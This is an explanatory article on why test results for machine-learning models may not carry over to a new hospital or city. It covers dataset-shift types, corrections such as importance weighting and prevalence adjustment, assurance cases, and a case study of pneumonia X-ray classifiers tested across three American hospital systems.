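# When machine-learning models move to a new hospital, clinic or city: failures of representative data

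## What it means to claim that data represent a deployment site

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals use such models to look for disease in X-rays and to identify patients who may be getting worse, and car makers use them to detect pedestrians and road signs in camera images. Developers usually build a model from data gathered in a few places and then release it to many others. A deployment site is a particular hospital, clinic or city where the model is used, with its own population, equipment and procedures. Somebody has to judge beforehand whether the model will be safe there. People who conclude that it will be usually argue that the model did well on test data and that those data represent the site.

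### Examples in place of a specification

Suppose developers want a model that detects pneumonia. They collect tens of thousands of chest X-rays and label each one, usually with a radiologist's judgment of whether pneumonia is present. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an image's pixels into a score between 0 and 1. To train it, the developers run the images through the function, compare each score with its label, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what pneumonia looks like, so any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error can end up in the function, including patterns unrelated to the lungs.

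Engineers build conventional safety-critical software from a specification, a written statement of what a component must do with its inputs, and check the component against it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined whether this method works for learned components. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics and software in cars, assumes that engineers can specify safety requirements completely. They cannot do this for recognising pedestrians, because rules define the category only in part and people need examples for the rest, which is why developers turned to learning in the first place. "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification," Salay and Czarnecki concluded, because a specification covers an unlimited number of cases, while a training set is finite and may not even be typical of what the component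 will meet. By their count, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, about half of its verification and testing methods cannot be used without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, think the novelty of machine learning's specification problem is overstated, because software engineers have always had to cope with weak or wrong specifications. That is fair, but a reviewer can at least read a weak specification and find fault with it. With a learned model, assumptions about the setting often stay implicit in the choice of training data, a problem that *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) describes as still open. If no one collected X-rays from portable machines, the omission may not be written down anywhere. Hawkins, Paterson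 and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from safety engineers at the University of York, describe the data as encoding the requirements that the finished model will embody. Developers therefore have to justify their claims about the data as engineers in other fields justify their claims about a specification.

### Why a held-out test counts as evidence

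A model's score on the data used to fit it is a poor guide to how it will perform on other patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used the records of 20,207 trauma patients from a clinical trial to fit models that predicted death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were pure noise. They then scored each model on the same data they had used to fit it. The score measured how well a model ranked patients by risk, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815, while models fitted to small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1.

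Developers therefore set part of the data aside, train on the rest, and count the model's errors on the part they set aside. If they choose the held-out cases at random, those cases are a fair sample of what the source produces, so their error rate estimates the error rate on further cases from it. The margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. A model that catches 80 of 100 sick patients in such a test probably catches between 71% and 87% of sick patients from that source in the long run. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover data from other sources. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the result as evidence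 in a safety argument that the model meets its requirements.

An internal test uses held-out data from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses data from a source that supplied no training data, such as another hospital. Authors often call the two parts of a random split independent, but Collins and colleagues reject this as a misnomer because both parts come from one dataset. The word "validation" is also ambiguous. In draft guidance of January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that AI developers often use it for tuning a model during training, whereas in device regulation it means objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use.

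### Measures of performance on 1,000 patients

One hypothetical test can define the measures that medical studies report. A model assigns each of 1,000 patients either a 40% or a 2.5% risk of having a disease, and the hospital flags everyone with a 40% risk.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (40% risk) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged (2.5% risk) | 20 | 780 | 800 |
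| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, 780 of 900, or 87%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, 80 of 200, or 40%, and is the one staff who answer the alarms will notice. It depends on prevalence as well as on the model, so it drops at a hospital with a smaller share of sick patients even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

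All of these except prevalence change with the threshold for flagging. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The 100 sick and 900 healthy patients in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The sick patient has the higher risk in 80 × 780 = 62,400 of them, and another 25,200 are ties, so the AUC is (62,400 + 12,600) / 90,000, or 0.83.

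Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 200 patients with a stated risk of 40% were sick, as were 20 of the 800 with a stated risk of 2.5%. AUC does not measure calibration, since it uses only the order of the risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an ovarian cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a doctor following the model would then steer even a woman at extreme risk away from the surgery she needs. Milder miscalibration happens in practice. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and by 2011 its average estimate for patients in Great Britain and Ireland was 7.6%, while 2.8% of them died. Van Calster, Steyerberg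 and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that its AUC had shown no systematic decline over the previous ten years. They add that calibration usually worsens more than ranking when a model is used in a new place or at a later time.

### Relevant data and representative data

Data are relevant to a site if they concern the task and the conditions that the model will face there. For an X-ray model meant for British hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues would require images typical of the machines used there, because machines elsewhere may process images differently and leave different artefacts. Data are representative if they also contain the site's conditions in proportions that let test results predict results at the site.

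Relevant data can be badly unrepresentative. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model by the company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure. The training records concerned the right disease, but 93.6% of the patients were men, and the model was meant for both sexes. Suppose a hypothetical model catches 90% of cases among men and 60% among women. If men make up 93.6% of the test cases, overall sensitivity is 0.936 × 90% + 0.064 × 60%, or about 88%. At a hospital where half the cases are women, it is 75%. The test would overstate the model's sensitivity at that hospital even if every label were correct and every patient belonged in the test.

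The word "representative" has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) draws on the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who classified the uses of "representative sample" in 1979. One use was to call a sample representative without giving any reason, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard still found in a 2021 machine-learning paper. Another was the miniature, a sample with the same proportions as the population. Coverage is a looser standard that requires only that every relevant group appear in the sample.

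Miniature and coverage conflict in safety work because dangerous situations are rare, so a faithful miniature contains few of them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want a separate test set, hidden from the developers, that concentrates on hard but realistic cases, such as a car approaching on the wrong side of an icy road in fog. This set is good for finding failures, but its average score doesn't predict performance in an ordinary week. Testers can serve both aims by reporting results for each group, because anyone who knows the site's proportions can then reweight them, as in the kidney arithmetic above.

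The population's proportions are hard to know. A single mismatch can refute a claim of representativeness, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard remark that such a claim is easier to dismiss than to prove. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that proof is impossible if the population's distribution is unknown. The number of groups also multiplies with each characteristic considered. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a road-sign reader must handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. These make 16,856 combinations, and real roads vary in many more ways.

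### The argument in four premises

Safety engineers lay out claims of this kind in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many engineers call it a safety case, though *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) keeps "assurance case" as the wider term, which also covers properties other than safety. Engineers break a top claim into smaller ones until each rests on something concrete, such as a test report. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which stresses that engineers should keep the case up to date from early development until the system is retired. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners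 believe they do. They are useful here because they separate a piece of evidence from the reasoning that connects it to a claim.

Four premises must hold for a good test result to support the claim that the model will do as well at the deployment site.

1. Description: a list of properties (age, sex, severity of disease and so on) captures what matters about the site.
2. Match: the test data match the site on the properties in that list.
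3. No hidden difference: nothing left off the list both differs between the data and the site and changes the model's output.
4. Same task: labels, thresholds and use mean the same at the site as they did in the test.

If all four premises are true, test performance carries over to the site. Suppose we sort the patients into groups by the listed properties, and let *p*(*g*) be the share of patients in group *g* and *a*(*g*) the proportion of that group the model gets right. Overall accuracy, both in the test and at the site, is the sum of *p*(*g*) × *a*(*g*) over all groups. Premise 2 makes the shares equal in both places. Premise 3 makes the accuracy within each group equal, provided that the list in premise 1 is fine enough to separate patients who differ in ways that ought to affect the answer. Premise 4 ensures that "right" means the same thing in both places.

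Different people have to justify premises 1 and 3, although the two look alike. Premise 1 is about the site and the task, so doctors who know the hospital can say whether the list omits anything medically important. Premise 3 is about one particular model, whose output may depend on something no doctor would think to list, such as a faint artefact of one make of scanner. Medical knowledge cannot rule out such a dependence. But premise 3 is less demanding than it may sound, because a hidden factor can do harm only if it both affects the output and differs between the two places.

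The other premises fail in more familiar ways. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the other centres. Test data from the specialist centres would violate premise 2 if the model were deployed at an ordinary hospital. Premise 4 can fail because experts disagree about labels. They cite a case in which seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on 52. A model that reproduces one hospital's labels perfectly may therefore be judged wrong at another.

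### Why an internal test cannot check premise 3

In an internal test, the training and test data come from the same machines, staff and record-keeping habits. If an unlisted property happens to be correlated with the disease in these data, a model that relies on it does well in both training and testing. The score is accurate for that source, but only data without that correlation would expose the model's reliance on the property, and a random split produces such data only by luck.

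Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays taken at several sites. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random held-out set. When the researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on features of the hospital's process, including the scanner's model and manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill at detecting fractures came from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. The researchers found this in their own data, but only because the hospitals had recorded the scanner and order priority and someone thought to check them. Premise 3 is about properties that nobody has named, so it does not cover ones that someone has named and checked.

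D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data with the same method, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. The models had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently from one another on tests that simulated practical conditions, in medical imaging and several other fields. Models with the same held-out score can therefore depend on different hidden properties, and a developer cannot use the score to choose between them.

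Unlabelled X-rays from a hospital cost little to collect, but in general they are not enough to show how accurate a model will be there. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that accuracy at a new site cannot be determined even from complete knowledge of the original source and of the new site's inputs. Someone must add an assumption that fixes how the right answers relate to the inputs at the site, which amounts to assuming what kind of dataset shift (difference between the two distributions) has taken place. They also offer a practical method, which finds the confidence level at which the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source, then predicts that accuracy at the new site equals the share of cases there above the same level. On a wide range of image and text datasets, its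 estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. By their theorem, the method must still go wrong under some shifts, and unlabelled data will not reveal which kind of shift a hospital has.

An external test does test premise 3, because many unlisted things change at once at a new hospital, but it tests the premise only for that hospital and period. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so at the next hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

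## The kinds of dataset shift and what each does to a test result

Compared with the hospital that supplied the test data, a new hospital may have older patients, fewer cases of the disease, different diagnostic criteria or a different scanner. Researchers classify such differences by which part of the data's probability distribution changes. The classification matters because a correction that gives the right answer for one kind of shift can give a badly wrong one for another.

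### Two ways to split one distribution

Let *x* be the input, such as an X-ray, and *y* the correct answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of each pair of input and answer in the development data, which is all the data developers use to train, tune and test a model before release. Let *q*(*x*, *y*) be the same probability at the deployment site. Dataset shift is any difference between *p* and *q*. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommended this term in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, after finding six other names for the same idea.

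The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the distribution:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

In the first line, *p*(*x*) is how often each kind of X-ray turns up, and *p*(*y* | *x*), read "*y* given *x*", is the share of patients with that kind of X-ray who have pneumonia. In the second, *p*(*y*) is the prevalence of pneumonia, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is how often each kind of X-ray turns up among people with pneumonia and among people without it. Both lines are true of any data. Which one is more useful depends on what causes what, because a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effects. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as an example of the input determining the answer, because the user's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraudulent. In diagnosis the answer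 usually determines the input, because disease produces symptoms.

Covariate shift is a change in *p*(*x*), the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a clinic might see a larger share of old patients than the development data contain, but a given X-ray would indicate the same chance of disease in both places.

Label shift is a change in *p*(*y*) while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, more people have pneumonia in winter, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it does in summer. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that label shift also changes the probability of disease given the input. During a pneumonia epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia, even though the definitions of both are unchanged.

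Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. It happens when one hospital's radiologists define pneumonia more strictly than another's, or when a self-driving car is moved to a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines acquisition shift using a third variable, *z*, the patient's real anatomy. Nobody observes *z* directly, and the paper treats the image *x* as an imperfect measurement of it. Acquisition shift is a change in *p*(*x* | *z*), so the same lungs produce a different image on a different scanner.

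### Where the vocabularies disagree

Castro and colleagues thought the general terms for dataset shift were too abstract for medicine, so they proposed five of their own. They say these correspond only roughly to the general terms.

| Medical term | What differs between the two places | Examples | Nearest general term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | The mix of anatomies | Ages, sexes, diets, genetics | Covariate shift |
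| Annotation shift | The label given to the same image | Labelling policy, annotators' experience | Concept shift |
| Prevalence shift | How common each answer is | Balance of cases and controls | Label shift |
| Manifestation shift | How the disease shows in the body | Different physical signs of one disease | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition shift | How the same anatomy is recorded | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Domain shift |

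Which terms apply depends on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing the image could have changed the label. If dermatologists rated photographs of moles by eye, it could, so the image causes the label and the relevant shifts are in population and annotation. If a laboratory examined tissue from each mole, editing the photograph would not have changed the label. The disease then causes the mole's appearance in the image, and the relevant shifts are in prevalence and manifestation.

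Amos Storkey, in his 2009 chapter of the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, defined covariate shift and prior probability shift (another name for label shift) by how the data arise. Moreno-Torres and colleagues follow him and allow covariate shift only where inputs cause answers, while Lipton and colleagues look only at which factor of the joint distribution stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), which the usual definition holds fixed. They limit concept shift to cases where the inputs, or in diagnosis the prevalence, do not change. They considered simultaneous changes in both factors rare and "impossible to solve", but such changes are unlikely to be rare when a model moves between hospitals, because patients, staff and equipment all change together.

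*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) classes both a new scanner and a new mix of patients as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat them as separate kinds of shift. Separating them is more useful for safety because a hospital with older patients needs test data that include older patients, while a hospital with a different scanner needs images from that scanner, whatever the patients' ages.

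### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in group A and 60% in group B. If the test data contain 95% group A and 5% group B, its test accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 88.5%. At a site with 30% group A and 70% group B, its accuracy is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 69%. The error rate nearly triples, from 11.5% to 31%, although the model's accuracy within each group is unchanged.

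Castro and colleagues call population shift "directly transportable" because the best possible predictor is the same in both places. A real model can still perform worse in the new place, because it is never the best possible predictor and tends to be furthest from it for patients who were rare in its training data.

Importance weighting corrects the test result without any new labels. Let *a*(*x*) be the model's accuracy on inputs of kind *x*. Accuracy at the site is the sum of *q*(*x*) × *a*(*x*) over all kinds of input. Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged and turns it into an average over the development data:

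accuracy at the site = average over the development data of *w*(*x*) × (1 if the model is right, 0 if wrong), where *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

Each test case is weighted by how common its kind is at the site divided by how common it is in the test set. In the example, a patient in group A counts 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.32 times, and a patient in group B counts 0.70 / 0.05, or 14 times. The weighted accuracy is 0.69, as expected. This method requires *a*(*x*) to be the same in both places, which follows from the assumption of covariate shift.

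The corrected figure is much less certain than the original. A test on 1,000 patients has only 50 from group B, and the weighted result depends mostly on those 50. The margin of error (at 95% confidence) grows from about two percentage points either way to nearly ten. A developer who expects to deploy at many kinds of site would do better to collect data on more patients from the rare group than to rely on weights.

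Weighting fails when the site contains inputs that the test data lack. Suppose the site has 30% group A, 50% group B and 20% group C, and nobody in group C is in the test data. Then *p*(*x*) is zero for group C and its weight is undefined. Groups A and B contribute 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57 to the accuracy, and group C adds between 0 and 0.20, depending on the model's unmeasured accuracy for that group. Dividing 0.57 by the 80% of patients covered gives 0.71, but this assumes, without evidence, that the model does as well for group C as it does on average for the other two. Theorists therefore make overlap an explicit condition, which *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) calls "dominance". Castro and colleagues say there are no guarantees about kinds of variation missing from the training data.

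Missing labels cause a similar problem within the development data. Doctors usually take tissue from a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of moles with laboratory diagnoses leaves out most harmless-looking ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) handles this with a second weight, equal to one divided by the probability that a case of that kind gets a label. If doctors biopsy one in five moles of some type, each biopsied mole counts five times. This weighting can't correct for types that doctors never biopsy.

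A developer who claims that data are "representative with respect to age" is claiming more than a matching age distribution. The data must include every age band found at the site, and patients of the same age must be alike in both places in whatever else affects the model's accuracy, which ages alone cannot show. Suppose lung disease depends on age and smoking in the same way everywhere, but the site has more smokers at every age. The risk given both age and smoking is the same in both places, so only *p*(*x*) has changed, but the risk given age alone is higher at the site. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that covariate shift in a full set of inputs need not remain covariate shift once an analyst simplifies them. Weighting by age and sex therefore needs its own justification, even if there is a convincing argument that the X-rays themselves mean the same everywhere.

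### Label shift and false alarms

Suppose another model has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. The disease affects 34% of patients at one hospital and 1% at the other. Pneumonia prevalence differs by about this much between real X-ray collections in the United States.

| | Prevalence 34% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 3,230 of 3,400 | 95 of 100 |
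| Healthy patients flagged | 1,980 of 6,600 | 2,970 of 9,900 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.825 |

At the first hospital, most of the patients the model flags have the disease. At the second, staff see about 31 false alarms for every real case and will probably start to ignore the model. A study that reported only AUC would have missed this problem, because AUC does not depend on the share of patients who are sick. Lipton and colleagues prove that if sick people's images have the same distribution in both places, the model's outputs for them do too, because the output depends on the disease only through the image. The same holds for healthy people, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC carry over.

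A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct the predicted risks with Bayes' rule. The odds of disease in a flagged patient at the first hospital are 3,230 to 1,980, or 1.63. The odds of disease among all patients fall by a factor of about 51, from 0.515 at the first hospital to 0.0101 at the second. Dividing 1.63 by 51 gives odds of 0.032 for a flagged patient at the second hospital, or a risk of 3%, as in the table.

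A test set therefore doesn't need to match a hospital's prevalence, because the hospital can redo this arithmetic for any prevalence. The arithmetic does assume that sick patients look the same in both places. A clinic whose patients arrive late, with advanced disease, has what Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. The model's sensitivity there may well be better than in the test, but the clinic can't calculate the difference from prevalence. The makers of a dataset can also cause label shift themselves, for example by balancing sick and healthy cases to help training, or by recruiting only patients admitted to a hospital.

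### What matching the patients leaves out

A claim that data match the site's patients does not cover how the data were labelled. Premise 4, that the task is the same, therefore needs separate evidence, such as a sample of test images relabelled by the site's own doctors. Castro and colleagues see no clear way to correct for labelling differences without assumptions about how they arise, and expect that someone may have to relabel at least part of the data.

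Matching the patients also does not account for differences in how hospitals record them. Anyone who claims that test data are "representative with respect to equipment" needs to list the scanners, settings and image-processing software covered, and to have enough test images from each to measure accuracy. Anything left off that list falls under premise 3, that no hidden difference affects the output. Engineers can reduce some acquisition differences by converting images to a common resolution and brightness scale. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification*, remedies for acquisition shift can work well against it but fail against a change in prevalence. A hospital whose model underperforms therefore needs to know which problem it has before choosing a remedy.

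Moving a model to a new site usually involves several kinds of shift at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on scans of mostly older patients from a powerful research scanner and then used on a younger population with ordinary clinical scanners. Image quality differs between the scanners, brains differ in size and appearance with age, and the mix of tumour types differs between the two populations.

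### Why unlabelled data do not settle which shift has happened

Unlabelled inputs from the site provide information about *q*(*x*) but not about *q*(*y* | *x*). They therefore cannot distinguish covariate shift, where *q*(*y* | *x*) equals *p*(*y* | *x*), from concept shift, where it does not. The same images could have the old labels or new ones. If only the labelling rule changes, the distribution of images stays the same, and a hospital that monitors only the images will not detect the change.

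Suppose the second hospital in the table knows only that the model flags 3,065 of its 10,000 patients, compared with 5,210 at the first hospital. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the flag is the only input.

If the cause is label shift, 1% of the patients are sick and 3% of the flagged ones are, as calculated above. If it is covariate shift, flagged and unflagged patients are as likely to be sick as they were at the first hospital (62% and 3.5%), so about 21% of the second hospital's patients are sick. Concept shift is compatible with any figure. The same count of flags is therefore consistent with a positive predictive value of 3% or 62%, and the hospital can find out which is right only by checking some of the flagged patients.

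Garg and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a general version of this example, in which the inputs are a mixture of two bell curves whose proportions change. A model's error at the new site depends on whether the change is covariate shift or label shift, and more data do not reveal which it is. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that the ambiguity can remain even when an analyst allows only shifts of one mathematical form. In its simplest example, the input carries no information about the answer, so the frequency of each answer can change without changing the inputs. Statistical software can be set to pick one solution anyway, but that does not supply the missing information.

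*Automatic dataset shift identification* proposes a procedure that classifies a detected shift as a change in prevalence, a covariate shift or both. The procedure has no category for concept shift, so a hospital using it would have to rule that out in some other way.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

Lipton and colleagues show that an analyst who assumes label shift can estimate the prevalence at a site, π, without any diagnoses from it. The model flags 95% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the share of all patients it flags is 0.95π + 0.30(1 − π). The observed share is 0.3065, which gives π = (0.3065 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.01, the correct prevalence. When there are more than two possible answers, the method solves a system of similar equations. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of the method in 1966.

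The method also assumes that *p*(*x* | *y*) = *q*(*x* | *y*), meaning that each disease state produces the same images in both places. It needs every answer that occurs at the site to occur in the development data, and a model whose outputs distinguish the answers. If the model flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate, the method would divide by zero.

Small violations of the main assumption can cause large errors when the disease is rare. If a different scanner lowers specificity from 0.70 to 0.69, the model flags 3,164 of the 10,000 patients and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.5%, when the true figure is 1%. Chance also adds error, and with this many patients the margin on an estimate of 1% is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

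Lipton and colleagues tested their method on collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, where it estimated the shift accurately and improved the corrected model's predictions. But they created the shifts by resampling the images, so the label-shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. For real data, they suggest reweighting the development images to the estimated prevalence and testing whether they resemble the site's images. A clear mismatch refutes label shift, but a match does not prove it, because another kind of shift might have produced the same images. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) acknowledges that analysts cannot verify such assumptions in practice. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that reliable predictions about every class require some restriction on *q*(*y* | *x*),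 but leaves open whether assumptions other than covariate shift and label shift might also suffice.

### A bound on error at the site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took a different approach. They did not assume a particular kind of shift and asked how bad the error at the site could be. Write err(*h*, *p*) for the error rate of a model *h* on the development distribution and err(*h*, *q*) for its error rate at the site. For every model in a given class, such as all neural networks of one design,

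err(*h*, *q*) ≤ err(*h*, *p*) + ½ *d*(*p*, *q*) + λ

The error at the site is at most the error in development, plus half of *d*, which measures how different the inputs are, plus λ, which measures how poorly even the best single model suits both places. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the development inputs and some fraction of the site's inputs, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs of models. λ is the smallest sum of errors in the two places that any one model in the class achieves. With a development error of 0.10, a *d* of 0.20 and a λ of 0.03, the error at the site is at most 0.23.

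The proof uses *h*\*, the model with the lowest total error across both places. Wherever *h* is wrong at the site, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so err(*h*, *q*) is at most err(*h*\*, *q*) plus their rate of disagreement at the site. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the development data plus ½ *d*. On the development data they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err(*h*, *p*) + err(*h*\*, *p*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the two errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

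The bound is a weak practical guarantee. It describes the worst case, so a large value is not evidence that the model will do badly. Estimating *d* from a finite sample adds a term that grows with the flexibility of the class, which the theory measures by its VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and 100,000 unlabelled images from each place, that term alone is about 6, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Researchers are still looking for useful bounds on error at a new site, including in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

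The bound is more useful for showing where the risk lies. An analyst can estimate *d* from unlabelled images. But if the images are identical in both places and the new site reverses every label, *d* is zero and λ is 1, because any prediction that is right in one place is wrong in the other. Ben-David and colleagues concentrated on *d* because they expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. Checking this at a particular hospital requires estimating λ, which takes labelled cases from that hospital.

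## Pneumonia classifiers in three American hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 labelled chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested each one on held-out images from the hospitals it was trained on and on images from elsewhere, which to their knowledge nobody had done before with X-ray networks. The highest internal score, an AUC of 0.931, came from a network trained and tested on images from two hospitals combined. The same network scored 0.815 at the third hospital.

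### The three collections

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Labelled as fluid around the lungs | 11.9% | 46.1% | 3.7% |

The NIH Clinical Center, in Maryland, is the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, and Mount Sinai is in New York. Pneumonia was about 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the other two sets, which Zech and colleagues attribute partly to differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines that staff wheeled to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient.

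The other reason is the labels. Curators in Indiana read the radiologists' reports and labelled the images by hand. At NIH, software with handwritten rules searched the reports for positive findings. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. They counted an image as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser definition than the one at NIH or Indiana. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the program's accuracy on 122 unseen reports. The program found 34 of the 41 with pneumonia and correctly marked 74 of the other 81 as negative. By the hand labels, 34% of those reports were positive, so the program's mistakes probably don't explain the high prevalence. The published figures do not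 show how much of it comes from sicker patients and how much from the looser definition, so premise 4, that the task is the same in both places, was in doubt even before any network was tested at another hospital.

The network was a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition design with about seven million parameters. The researchers started with a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They shrank each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels and trained the network to predict nine findings, but scored it only on pneumonia. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) sets, so no patient appeared in more than one set. They kept all the Indiana images for external testing of the pneumonia networks.

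### Scores by hospital

Each row of the table is one network, and each column is a test set. All figures are AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH + Mount Sinai | Indiana | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.787 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 0.871 |
| NIH + Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 | 0.934 |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external scores in five cases and found a statistically significant drop in three. The NIH network's score fell from 0.750 internally to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network's from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and the score of the network trained on both from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks also scored lower at Indiana than internally, but not significantly.

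Those two results are weak evidence that the networks kept their performance in Indiana, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai network there ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which is compatible with both no drop and a drop of 13 points. A hospital planning its own test has to work out beforehand how many cases it needs.

A model's score can drop at a new hospital because the model transfers poorly or because the new test set is harder. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 when tested at NIH, but the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so the Mount Sinai network was just 0.033 behind the local one. The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 behind the local network there. Comparing each network only with its own score at home would make the NIH network seem to transfer better.

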